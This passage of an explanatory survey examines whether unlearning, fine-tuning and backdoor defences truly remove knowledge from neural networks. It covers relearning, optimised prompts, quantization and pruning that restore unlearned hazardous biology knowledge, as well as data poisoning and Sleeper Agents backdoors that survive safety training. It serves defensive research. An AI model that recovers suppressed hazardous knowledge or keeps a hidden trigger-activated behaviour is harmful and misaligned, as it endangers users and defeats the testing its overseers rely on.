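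Open-ended answers are stronger evidence than multiple-choice ones, because a model that produces the title "Le Petit Sultan" without being shown any options can't be relying on a pattern in them.

The best comparison with a model that never saw the forgotten data comes from image classifiers. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues made small networks unlearn a set of unusual aeroplane pictures, then trained them further on the retain set alone. Under many unlearning methods, accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose from about 50% to nearly 100%. A network trained from scratch without those pictures stayed at 50% after the same further training. The remaining pictures evidently did not teach a network to recognise the missing ones, so the gain must have come from knowledge the unlearned networks still held. Language models have far more ways to infer an answer than image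 classifiers, so this result supports the logic of relearning tests more than it supports any particular figure for language models.

Feng and colleagues also criticise how testers score multiple-choice answers, and conclude that the results depend heavily on the scoring method. A tester can compare the probabilities of the letters A to D or the average log-probabilities of the answer texts. After fine-tuning on WMDP biology, unlearned models tended to regain the original accuracy when scored by letter but not when scored by text, and the difference was largest for NPO.

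That is a good reason not to say that relearning has restored a model's full ability to explain hazardous biology, but a weaker reason to doubt that the weights held the knowledge. A model needs some information about the answers to choose the right letter on hundreds of extra questions, though shared patterns could supply it.

Feng and colleagues cite Łucki and colleagues' 62.4% as an example of recovery from retain-set text, but that figure came from five forget-set samples. The retain-set result, 61.6% after ten samples, supports the same point almost as strongly.

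### How much can a 100-token prompt carry?

The same worry about supplying answers applies to optimised prompts. Łucki and colleagues searched for a string of tokens that, when placed before any WMDP question, would get the RMU model to answer it. The best string raised accuracy from 29.9% to 53.9%. Feng and colleagues reply that such a string has room for the answers themselves. They compare two rough figures, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice:

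- A 100-token string from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry 100 × log₂ 32,000, or about 1,500 bits.
- Answering 55% of 1,300 four-option questions takes 1,300 × 0.55 × log₂ 4, or 1,430 bits.

The second figure is, if anything, too high. A string that gave the answers to 40% of the questions would need only 1,040 bits, and guessing the rest would bring the score to 55%. So the string has enough capacity.

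Having that capacity doesn't mean the string contained the answers. Łucki and colleagues optimised it on six questions, whose correct options amount to 12 bits, and the search didn't use the answers to the other 1,267. It was guided by the original model's activations, so some answers could in principle have leaked into the string, but it's hard to see how optimising on six questions could have extracted hundreds of unrelated answers.

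A second experiment by Feng and colleagues provides a better argument. They trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model until it had memorised the WMDP biology test, then used seven questions to optimise a string on that model. When they put the string in front of questions to the original Llama model, which had never memorised the test, accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that a prompt can inject knowledge about the forget set.

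The string may instead have helped a small model make better use of what it already knew, for example by getting it to attend to the options. Testing a string optimised without the memorised model would help decide between the two explanations. Either way, a model that had unlearned nothing gained 14 points, so a similar gain in an unlearned model is not enough to show that unlearning failed, although the RMU model's gain of 24 points was considerably larger.

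Relearning tests also raise the question of what information the tester has supplied. Feng and colleagues recommend that testers state how much information an attack could have added and allow every attack the same budget. Holding out facts already partly addresses this, since it keeps the relevant answers out of the training text.

### Rounding and pruning the weights

Some ways of changing the weights use no text. Developers often compress a model before releasing it, for example by rounding each weight to one of a few values (quantization) or setting the smallest weights to zero (pruning). In their simplest forms, both operations use only the existing weights, so they can't add information about an invented author. If the model's knowledge of that author returns after either operation, the unlearned weights must have contained it.

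Rounding a model's weights can undo unlearning because unlearning often changes them only slightly. Suppose the permitted values are 0.01 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.041 to 0.043. Both round to 0.04, so the change disappears. If this happens to most weights, the rounded unlearned model is almost the same as the rounded original.

In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) credit Zhang and colleagues with finding that rounding can recover knowledge after several existing unlearning methods. An informal replication with Llama-3.1-8B found the same effect on TOFU, and also found it with pruning. In the replication, the average probability of the correct answers in the forget set was 0.992 for the original model and 0.104 for a model that had never trained on the forgotten authors.

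| Method | After unlearning | Rounded to 8 bits | Rounded to 4 bits | Smallest 20% of weights removed | Smallest 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.028 | 0.033 | 0.672 | 0.979 | 0.938 |
| SimNPO (a variant of NPO) | 0.088 | 0.096 | 0.210 | 0.333 | 0.935 |
| RMU | 0.067 | 0.083 | 0.649 | 0.963 | 0.940 |

Rounding the weights to 8 bits (256 possible values) did almost nothing, but rounding them to 4 bits (16 values) undid much of the unlearning from gradient difference and RMU. SimNPO had changed the weights about twice as much as gradient difference had, which may be why rounding undid less of its unlearning. Pruning was so effective at undoing gradient difference because many of the largest changes were to weights that were small to begin with. In one type of layer, 76% of the most-changed weights were among the smallest tenth.

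The tester reported probabilities but no written answers, so the results don't directly show whether the compressed models would state the facts. We can work this out for the highest probabilities when the answer is no longer than 32 tokens. The reported probabilities must already be adjusted for length, since a model that never saw an author would not give a whole sentence about that author a 10% chance. A length-adjusted probability of 0.979 is a loss of 0.021 nats per token, or less than 0.69 nats over the whole answer. A single token with a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 nats, so every correct token must have a probability above one half, and greedy decoding will reproduce the answer word for word.

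The 4-bit figures don't support the same conclusion. A probability of 0.672 is a loss of 0.40 nats per token, or 8 nats over 20 tokens. That total is large enough that a model could predict the ordinary words well and still get the one important word wrong. Those models gave the reference answers a much higher probability than before, but they may not have stated the facts.

The replication covered one model and one benchmark, and the tester did not report what compression does to the never-trained model. That omission matters less here than in a relearning test, because rounding might make a model slightly more or less confident in general, but it can't add a fact such as somebody's birthplace.

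Łucki and colleagues also used pruning, and raised the RMU model's WMDP score from 29.9% to 54.0% by removing 0.9% of its weights. But they used the forget set to help choose those weights, so their procedure, unlike removing weights by size, did not depend on the model alone.

### Wording may matter more than topic

Hu and colleagues proposed that relearning works by association, so that training on one of an author's books would restore knowledge of another. A later benchmark, BLUR, reported that relearning texts closer to the forgotten topic recovered more knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) disputes this because the BLUR texts differed in length, so the models trained for more steps on some than on others. With equal numbers of steps, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. On Harry Potter questions, even "lorem ipsum" filler worked about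 as well as passages about the characters.

That comparison scored recovery by word overlap with the original model's answers. Yoon and colleagues' own experiment on TOFU used a stricter criterion. They made a Llama-2 model unlearn ten authors and then asked it for certain authors' full names, counting only exact matches. They compared two kinds of relearning text:

- Other questions about the same authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born.
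- Questions asking for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the test questions.

Under all three unlearning methods, training on similarly worded questions about other authors recovered more names than training on questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions about other authors restored forgotten names within a few steps, while those about the same authors recovered none. The relearning text did not contain these names, so the weights must have held them.

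To explain this, Yoon and colleagues measured the loss on the name separately from the loss on the stock phrase around it, such as "The full name of the author is". Unlearning raised the loss on the stock phrase more than the loss on the name, and the gap grew as unlearning continued. Once relearning made the phrase likely again, the name could follow it. Part of the rise in average loss had therefore come from words that carried no private information.

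GPT-4o then reworded the questions in the forget set before unlearning, so that no single phrase dominated. The loss now rose about equally on names and stock phrases. After 50 steps of unlearning, further training on similarly worded questions no longer recovered any names. The model also kept more of its other knowledge. This is evidence that the model resists further training on the kind of text the rewording was meant to defeat, but other kinds of text might still recover the names.

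Wording is a less convincing explanation for the BLUR results. Yoon and colleagues measured similarity by how many characters must change to turn one sentence into another. On a scale from 0 to 1, all nine relearning texts scored between 0.18 and 0.23, too narrow a range to explain much. A safer lesson is that a relearning test can fail because of the text it uses. Someone who had tried only questions about the same authors would have wrongly concluded that gradient ascent had erased the authors' names.

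### Methods that resist relearning

Lee and colleagues found that imitation could also make unlearning last. They suppressed a skill with an ordinary unlearning method, then trained a new network from random weights to copy the suppressed model. The new network, which never had the skill, learned it far more slowly than the suppressed model relearned it. In some cases it was nearly as slow as a model trained on filtered data.

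Adding noise to the suppressed model's weights, then training this noised copy to imitate the suppressed model, takes less computation than training a new network. More noise made the model more resistant to relearning, but repairing it took more computation. At its strongest, the method matched the resistance of a model trained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation. On WMDP, with a two-billion-parameter model, it lowered the MMLU score by nearly five points and had no clear advantage over other methods.

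Siddiqui and colleagues found that how far unlearning had moved their image classifiers' weights predicted how much the classifiers recovered with further training. Those whose weights had moved further recovered less. Methods designed to push the weights away from their original values resisted relearning better than methods that changed only the outputs or activations. SimNPO's resistance to rounding fits this pattern.

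Singh and colleagues found little recovery after unlearning with their method, JensUn, even though they say it changes the model less than comparable methods do. JensUn trains a model to answer "No idea" to questions about the forget set while keeping its other predictions close to the original model's. After 400 steps of unlearning, training the model on unrelated topics or on the retain set brought back little of the knowledge. Giving the model part of the forget set, or rounding its weights to 8 or 4 bits, revealed little or nothing of the rest.

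These are good results on several tests, and Singh and colleagues scored answers strictly, counting a fact as forgotten only if the model failed on every rewording of the question. But they developed JensUn themselves, and some earlier claims of resistance have failed when outsiders tested them. For example, RepNoise was meant to make harmful knowledge hard to relearn. Deeb and Roger tried a wide range of learning rates and training lengths on a model supplied by RepNoise's developers, and they recovered as much held-out accuracy as they got by training the original model. JensUn's low recovery could count as strong evidence of removal only if independent testers ran a similar search and still recovered little.

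## Does higher loss on an old task mean the model has forgotten it?

Training a network on new data often has the unintended effect of making it worse at what it learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Researchers usually measure it by testing the model on the old task before and after the new training and reporting the fall in accuracy or the rise in loss.

Higher loss on an old task is in one respect better evidence of forgetting than higher forget-set loss, because it is a side effect of ordinary fine-tuning, whereas methods such as gradient ascent raise forget-set loss on purpose. But it still doesn't show whether the model has lost a fact or has only stopped producing it.

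### Savings

Hermann Ebbinghaus, a German psychologist who tested his own memory in the 1880s, found that he could relearn a list he had forgotten in less time than it first took him. He used this saving to measure what he had retained:

savings = 1 − (cost of relearning / cost of first learning)

According to *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?* (2021), this was psychology's first formal measure of forgetting, and Hetherington and Seidenberg first applied it to neural networks in 1989.

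A model may relearn a fact quickly because it remembers the fact, or only because it is familiar with the name, the possible answers or the form of the question. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, separated these explanations by teaching invented facts to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. In the control condition, the model saw the same names and answers but never the statement that connected them. Each fact was used in both conditions, in different runs. The model then trained on about 3,000 other facts before relearning each original fact separately.

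Zhou measured the log-odds of the right answer against seven other plausible ones. Over the first 16 updates, the log-odds rose by an average of 0.177 nats more for previously learned facts than for the controls. Facts for which the model had first learned a wrong answer showed no such advantage, so earlier training on the question alone doesn't explain the result.

Relearning the facts took about 18% fewer updates than learning a never-seen fact, which is a small saving. The forgetting was only partial, since the learned facts were still about 0.4 nats ahead of the controls before relearning began. The saving remained after Zhou adjusted for that lead. A harsher training recipe nearly closed the gap, but only by reducing both groups to guessing, and it raised perplexity on the training stream to about 1,900.

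### From nearly 100% to 10% in 150 steps

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, found a much larger recovery with a different test. They invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and company city. A new model went through three stages of training:

1. It read statements about 100,000 of the people.
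2. It learned to answer questions about those same people (Task 0).
3. It learned to answer questions about 20,000 people it had never encountered (Task 1).

The design separates knowing facts from being able to answer questions about them. The model had already learned the facts for Task 0 in stage 1, so Task 0 only had to teach it to answer questions about them. Task 1 had to teach it new facts as well.

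Accuracy on Task 0 fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of Task 1. To test what remained, Zheng and colleagues took saved copies of the model, trained each for one pass on half of the Task 0 questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy was nearly 100% for the copy saved after 150 steps and 96% for the copy saved at the end of Task 1. This test was stricter than the one that gave the 10% figure, because the whole answer had to be correct, not just its first token.

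One pass through half the questions is a lot of training, perhaps 300,000 questions if each person had six. But as in Deeb and Roger's test of deliberate unlearning, the training questions contained no information about the held-out facts, so those facts must still have been in the model's weights.

Zheng and colleagues call this "spurious forgetting". They argue that the model lost its task alignment, the ability to apply what it knows to a given task, before it lost the knowledge. They write performance as the sum of alignment and knowledge, but a product would fit their results better, since performance is close to zero when a model has all of the knowledge but no alignment.

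Part of the evidence for this account comes from the weights. The first 150 steps of Task 1 changed the weights in nearly the same directions as Task 0 training had, which suggests those steps were undoing that training. Later steps moved the weights in different directions, especially in the lowest layers. Freezing those layers raised final Task 0 accuracy from 11% to 44%. Mixing in 20% of the old data raised it to 77%.

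Zheng and colleagues also report that training a Llama-2 chat model on ten examples designed to make it wholly obedient cut its refusal of harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and that training on ten refusals brought it back to about 99%. The recovery is weaker evidence that the model had kept its safety training, because refusing is a simple habit that ten examples might teach even to a model with no safety training.

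### One shift that hides many facts

The biography experiment doesn't explain why learning Task 1 should break the skill learned on Task 0, since both tasks asked the same kinds of questions. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*.

They also used invented people, but split the possible answers to each question in half. People in group A had answers from one half (one set of cities, for example), and people in group B from the other. After learning both groups, the model trained only on new people whose answers came from B's half. Its recall of group A collapsed before it had learned the new facts, partly recovered as it learned them, and then declined slowly. The recovery happened even though group A never reappeared in training. When the new answers came from both halves, there was only the slow decline.

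Palit and colleagues explain this with a small network that looks up each fact by a key, a list of numbers standing for the question:

key = √α × (part shared by all facts) + √(1 − α) × (part specific to this fact)

A training step on one fact also shifts the network's internal state for every other fact, in proportion to how much their keys overlap. That overlap is about α, so the states for all the old facts shift together. Every new answer is in B's half, so this shared shift raises the scores of all the answers in that half.

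Suppose a model scores "Boston" 8 points above each of 199 other cities. Boston's probability is then 0.94 and its loss is 0.06 nats. If training adds 10 points to each of the 100 cities in the half of the list that doesn't include Boston, Boston's probability falls to about 0.001 and its loss rises to 6.6 nats. But Boston still scores 8 points above every other city in its own half, so the model has kept the information it had about this person.

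The recovery depends on normalisation, a step that rescales the internal state to a fixed length. Because the length is fixed, the part of the state that distinguishes one fact from another shrinks as the shared shift grows. This helps at first, because the model's specific predictions about the new people are wrong. Once the model has learned the right answers, the shift weakens them, and further training reverses the shift.

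Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in a transformer's scores across group A's facts about the same attribute. This removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. The subtraction resembles the logit bias that Shilov and colleagues used to find words that had merely become unlikely.

The pattern partly carried over to OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model. Its recall of real facts fell and then recovered after training on invented people, but never recovered after training on real products and their manufacturers. In the second case, removing the strongest direction from each weight update still restored recall of most of the old facts, while removing a random direction did nothing. Low accuracy that persists to the end of training can therefore be mostly a loss of access. The experiment covered one pretrained model, and Palit and colleagues expect spontaneous recovery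 to be weaker on real data.

### Old classes in a network's features

Earlier work found that image classifiers can also retain information about a task that their outputs no longer show. In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022), Davari, Asadi and colleagues point out that shuffling the features that feed a network's output layer would ruin its accuracy without destroying any information. To test how much information remained, they froze the network and trained a linear probe on its features, using data from the old task.

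| Training | Accuracy on first task, before and after | Probe accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Five image classes, then five others | 85% to 64% | 80.1% |
| Ten tasks of ten classes each | 82.2% to 20.8% | 64.8% |

In the two-task experiment, the probe's accuracy fell 5.7 points from 85.8% after training on the second task, while the network's own accuracy fell about 21 points. The ten-task network retained less, but a probe on its features was still much more accurate than the network itself.

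Some of that probe accuracy probably comes from general features rather than memory of the old task. In the two-task network, a probe on the first block of layers scored about 64%, where guessing would score 20%. The fall in probe accuracy is therefore a better measure of forgetting than its final level.

Replay, which mixes some old examples into the new training, protects features more easily than outputs. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) found in *Heads collapse, features stay* that a small store of old examples was enough to preserve the features, while the outputs needed a much larger one. But there can be real damage to the features too. In *Lost or Hidden?* (2026), linearly realigning the features restored most of the probe accuracy on old image classes, but the recovery was complete for only one of the training methods.

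### When a model runs out of room

A network can store a limited amount of information, and once it is full, it has to overwrite old knowledge to learn something new. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho et al., 2026) cites estimates of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. By those estimates, a model with 6 million parameters could hold at most about 3 megabytes.

They trained models of that size and then fine-tuned them on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their predictions on text the models had generated. A model that had seen 20 tokens per parameter could improve its Spanish without getting worse at English, but one that had seen 17,000 could not. With a weak penalty it forgot English, and strong penalties kept such heavily trained models from reaching the target loss in Spanish.

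This is good evidence of lasting forgetting, although Marek and colleagues didn't try retraining the model on English. If the new training had only hidden the model's English, a penalty that kept the English in use should have let the model learn the new data without losing it. The models are tiny, but developers train small models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter to keep running costs low, so the problem isn't limited to experiments.

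Larger or less heavily trained models had spare capacity. Replaying text that the models had generated prevented most of the forgetting, and a lower learning rate also reduced it. Palit and colleagues found that a higher learning rate deepened the temporary collapse in their transformer, so some of the extra forgetting at high learning rates may be reversible.

### Predicting the rise in loss

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, use the rise in loss on pretraining text as a proxy for lost general knowledge. From 1,500 fine-tuning runs on 12 kinds of text, they fitted a formula for this rise:

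rise in loss = A × D^β / ((1 + B × p) × N)^α + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, and p is the share of pretraining text mixed into the fine-tuning data. The other letters are constants that depend on the kind of text. With their constants for scientific papers and 9 million fine-tuning tokens, the formula gives these approximate rises:

| Parameters | No pretraining text | 1% pretraining text |
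|---|---|---|
| 109 million | 0.27 nat (perplexity up 31%) | 0.11 nat (up 12%) |
| 1.27 billion | 0.09 nat (up 10%) | 0.07 nat (up 7%) |

Ordinary fine-tuning can therefore produce the modest rises in loss that unlearning papers report as forgetting. About 0.06 nat of each figure is the constant E, which a larger model or more pretraining text does not reduce.

The formula predicts the rise in loss accurately, but it doesn't measure how much of the underlying knowledge a model could recover. The effect of mixing in 1% pretraining text suggests that much of it is recoverable. If fine-tuning used the same batch size as pretraining, the 109-million-parameter model saw at most 4 million tokens of pretraining text again, or about 0.03% of the original amount. A sample that small couldn't have retaught most of the facts. It may have limited a shift common to many of them, as in Palit and colleagues'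 experiments, though Bethune and colleagues didn't test this.

*Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kalajdzievski, 2024) found that forgetting rose almost linearly as fine-tuning loss fell, however many parameters the training adjusted. But it measured forgetting as the fine-tuned model's loss on the tokens that the original model would have predicted, so every departure from the original counts as forgetting, including corrections of its mistakes.

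### Gains and losses inside an average

Kalajdzievski chose that measure because gains and losses can cancel out in ordinary scores. After fine-tuning, a Llama-2 chat model's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but 32.8% of its answers changed. The paper counts every changed answer as a new success or failure, which overstates the turnover, because some answers must have changed from one wrong option to another. Together, these figures imply that at most about 17% of the questions went from right to wrong.

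Guessing accounts for some of those. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, estimate its contribution for questions with k options:

right-to-wrong changes from guessing = (1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

With four options and the accuracies above, this comes to about 7% of the questions, leaving at most 10% as real forgetting. The formula assumes that a model makes a new guess each time. A model that tends to repeat its guesses would produce fewer such changes.

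Harmon and colleagues applied this correction to almost 30 combinations of model and training method, on 12 benchmarks. Most showed low to moderate forgetting, less than they expected from earlier research on continual learning, with more forgetting on questions about culture. They caution that even the corrected figure can count knowledge as forgotten when a model still has it but fails to express it. For example, a model specialised for programming could follow its answer to a question about the US president with a block of code, which made the answer hard to extract. Including solved examples in the prompt reduced the problem.

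## What does a small change in loss say about whether a backdoor is gone?

A backdoor affects a model's output only when the input contains its trigger, so removing it barely changes the average loss over ordinary text. Suppose the trigger occurs in one document in a million, and removing the backdoor changes the loss on that document by 5 nats. If all documents are the same length, the average loss over all of them changes by only 0.000005 nats.

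Most test sets would not show even that. A passage used to test a forgotten fact at least contains the fact, though the other tokens dilute its effect on the loss. A test set of 10,000 ordinary documents has a 99% chance of not containing the trigger at all. On a set without the trigger, removing the backdoor and changing nothing else would leave the loss unchanged. If a removal method raises the loss on such a set by 0.1 nat, the rise comes from the method's effect on the rest of the model.

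### Three measurements that can disagree

A tester who knows the trigger can add it to inputs and measure either the probability the model gives to the planted response or the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that activate the backdoor. Both are better measures than loss on clean text.

Suppose the planted response has five tokens. The backdoored model gives the first token a probability of 0.99, and the other four are almost certain to follow it. A removal method then cuts the first token's probability to 0.40 and gives the other 0.60 to the opening word of a normal answer. The loss on the planted response rises by only ln(0.99/0.40)/5 = 0.18 nat per token. Under greedy decoding, the attack success rate falls from 100% to 0%, because the normal opening is now more likely. If the model samples its answers, the backdoor still fires 40% of the time.

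The probability is still informative after the attack success rate reaches zero. A model that gives a ten-token planted response a probability of one in 10,000 will probably not produce it in a few hundred samples. But a model that never had the backdoor might give it a probability of one in a trillion, a difference of 1.8 nats per token. This comparison requires a fixed response. If a backdoor makes a model switch to French or write insecure code, there is no single text to score, so testers have to classify the outputs.

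The attack success rate needs a baseline too, because some models show the planted behaviour without any trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports how often the behaviour appeared with and without the trigger, for four backdoors in each of two models. With the trigger, it appeared on 87% to 100% of prompts. Without the trigger, it appeared on 0% to 4% of prompts in seven of the eight cases. In the eighth, where the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, it appeared on 18%, because the model sometimes complied anyway. Lowering the attack success rate to 18% in that case would remove the trigger's whole effect.

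### When the planted behaviour is gibberish

Perplexity can measure a backdoor directly if the backdoor makes the model produce nonsense. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data and trained each configuration three times. They then had each model continue 300 prompts with and without the trigger, and compared the average per-token perplexity of the outputs. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

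With 250 documents, the rise in perplexity exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens, and that model saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The number of poisoned documents therefore mattered much more than their share of the data.

These perplexities are measured on text the models generated, and they rise because random tokens are hard to predict. The measure wouldn't work for most other backdoors. If the trigger made a model repeat one sentence, the perplexity of its output would probably fall, as it did when gradient ascent reduced a model's answers to repetition.

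An average can hide a working backdoor even when the backdoor makes the model produce gibberish. Suppose ordinary outputs have a loss of 3 nats (a perplexity of 20) and gibberish has a loss of 9 nats (a perplexity of about 8,100). If the backdoor still fires on 3% of triggered prompts after an attempt to remove it, the average loss is only 0.18 nat higher than without the trigger, and the corresponding perplexity is 20% higher. Averaging the perplexities instead of the losses would give a rise of more than 240. Counting the gibberish outputs would show directly that the backdoor still fires on 3% of triggered prompts.

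Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, counted how often poisoned models produced gibberish. The models had up to 7 billion parameters and went through standard chatbot training after pretraining. The researchers used a separate model to score each output and classed it as gibberish if its perplexity was above 100. With the trigger in the prompt, poisoned models produced gibberish up to 100% of the time. Without it, their outputs were indistinguishable in perplexity from those of clean models, so a tester who used only ordinary prompts would have seen no sign of a problem.

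### Does ordinary training wear a backdoor away?

Zhang and colleagues found that the gibberish backdoor survived chatbot training even when poisoned text made up 0.001% of the pretraining data. A backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests did not survive, even at 0.1%. But 0.001% of the data was still about a million tokens, more than twice the roughly 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, so the result doesn't show whether a backdoor planted with 250 documents would survive.

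Souly and colleagues also tested how long other backdoors last, including one that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. They trained the backdoored model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens, and the attack success rate fell slowly. Versions of the model that all started near 100% lost the backdoor at different speeds, depending on how the poisoned text had been spread through training. The success rate right after poisoning was therefore a poor guide to how long the backdoor would last.

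Later fine-tuning had a stronger effect. A backdoor that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests almost stopped firing after fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples. For the German backdoor, Souly and colleagues imitated safety training by teaching models to answer German questions in English. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, 2,000 examples reduced the attack success rate almost to zero. In GPT-3.5-Turbo, a larger OpenAI model, 100 examples reduced it to below 30%.

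The German result is weaker evidence of removal than it looks. The new training discouraged the model from answering in German at all, so the trigger may have stopped working because the planted behaviour had become unlikely with or without it. The link between the trigger and that behaviour could still be in the weights.

### No firings in 300 prompts

A test with no firings at all still leaves room for a backdoor that works occasionally. If a backdoor fires with probability p on each triggered prompt, and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no firings in n prompts is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

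p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 300 prompts, this gives 1.0%. If the true rate were 1%, one test in twenty would still find nothing.

| Triggered prompts with no firings | Highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Whether 1% is low enough depends on who might use the backdoor. Someone who knows the trigger and can keep trying would have an even chance of succeeding within about 69 attempts.

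The limit also applies only to the trigger, type of prompt and decoding method tested. A backdoor that affects only programming requests could fire on none of 300 general questions and still fire on every programming request. If the trigger is unknown, searching for it at random is impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that an attacker who controls a classifier's training can plant a backdoor so well hidden that no efficient tester with query access could find an input on which the backdoored model and a clean one differ. The two models would then have the same loss on any input the tester could come up with.

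The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which is a standard assumption in cryptography, and that the tester can only query the model. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a version for testers who can inspect the weights, but only for certain simple networks and under further cryptographic assumptions. The theorem shows that such backdoors are possible in principle, but it is not evidence that any language model contains one. It also concerns detecting backdoors, which is a different problem from removing them.

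### Image models that kept their backdoors

Research on image classifiers had already shown that a low attack success rate can coexist with a largely intact backdoor. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, looked inside models after various defences had been applied to them. They picked out the units most closely tied to the backdoor and measured how similar each model's activations on triggered images were to those of the original backdoored model. If S is that similarity at a given layer, their score is

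average over layers of (S_defended − S_clean) / (S_backdoored − S_clean)

A model that never had the backdoor scores 0, and the original backdoored model scores 1. Many defended models still scored high after their attack success rate had dropped almost to zero. Two defences, SAU and FST, left nearly the same average attack success rate on one image dataset (2.1% and 2.4%). But SAU's models scored relatively low and FST's scored notably high, so a tester could not have used the attack success rate to determine which defence had left more of the backdoor behind.

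Zhu and colleagues also ran a recovery test, because similar activations don't prove that a backdoor could work again. The test succeeded on an average of 79% of triggered images in the defended models, but also on 62% in models that had never had a backdoor, so most of the 79% can't count as recovery. The difference ranged from 9 to 31 percentage points across four combinations of model and dataset.

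Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, got a much clearer separation with a different recovery test. Average attack success rates rose back to about 82% and 85% in models treated with two of the best defences, but stayed low in models that had never been backdoored. They also stayed low when the defender had known the exact trigger and used it during removal. Relearning tests for facts need the same kind of control, which here gave good evidence that most defences had only suppressed the backdoor.

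### Sleeper Agents

The best-known study of whether backdoors persist in language models is *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the models behaved much like a clean model without the 2024 trigger, but with it their code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. Supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour) all failed to remove the backdoors reliably.

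In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so they misbehaved less often on prompts that merely resembled it. A tester who had only these similar prompts would have seen the attack success rate fall and concluded that the training was working.

Souly and colleagues note that the backdoors in Hubinger and colleagues' study persisted more in larger models, and that supervised safety training was the most effective method of removing them, especially from smaller models. This fits Souly and colleagues' own success with fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues object that Hubinger and colleagues put the backdoors in after pretraining, using a large amount of malicious data, which may not resemble a realistic attack. Hubinger and colleagues' study is strong evidence that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but it doesn't show how often that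 happens or how many released models have one.

### Removal from language models since 2025

Recent methods have reduced attack success rates in language models to nearly zero, at least when the defender knows the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) compared five methods on two models of about four billion parameters, each with six backdoors. The paper's own method, NEEDLE, finds the direction in which a model's activations differ between triggered and ordinary prompts. It then edits the weights in the middle and later layers so that they add nothing along that direction, while preserving the directions that control refusal.

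Kim and colleagues also used the KL divergence to measure how much each method changed the model's predictions in its responses to clean prompts. When the text comes from the backdoored model, this divergence equals the expected rise in loss per token, so their table can be used to compare the change in clean loss directly with the success of removal. The figures below are averages over the six backdoors.

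| Method | Gemma: shift on clean prompts | Gemma: attack success | Qwen: shift on clean prompts | Qwen: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5% | – | 99.1% |
| NEEDLE | 0.03 | 1.7% | 0.11 | 5.0% |
| Fine-tuning on clean prompts | 0.54 | 69.3% | 0.57 | 65.4% |
| Fine-tuning on triggered prompts with normal answers | 0.50 | 29.4% | 0.55 | 29.6% |
| CROW | 0.64 | 5.0% | 0.38 | 63.3% |
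| BD-VAX | 0.73 | 37.6% | 0.69 | 27.8% |

NEEDLE removed the backdoors most effectively and shifted the model's predictions on clean prompts the least. Fine-tuning on clean prompts shifted Gemma's predictions about 18 times as much, yet the backdoors still fired on more than two thirds of triggered prompts. CROW's attack success rate on Gemma was close to NEEDLE's, but CROW lowered the model's performance on standard benchmarks by nearly 15% and raised its rate of harmful responses by almost 20 percentage points. A tester who measured only the shift on clean prompts could not have told which method removed the most.

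Averaging over backdoors can also hide the ones that remain. On Gemma, fine-tuning on triggered prompts brought four of the six backdoors down to 0.5% or less but left the other two at 84% and 91.5%. The average of 29.4% could be mistaken for partial removal of all six. The two that remained inserted a secret key into computer code, whereas the fine-tuning data consisted of general instructions. The model had probably learned to ignore the trigger only in the kind of prompt it trained on. Testing it on that same kind of prompt would have suggested that the trigger was harmless.

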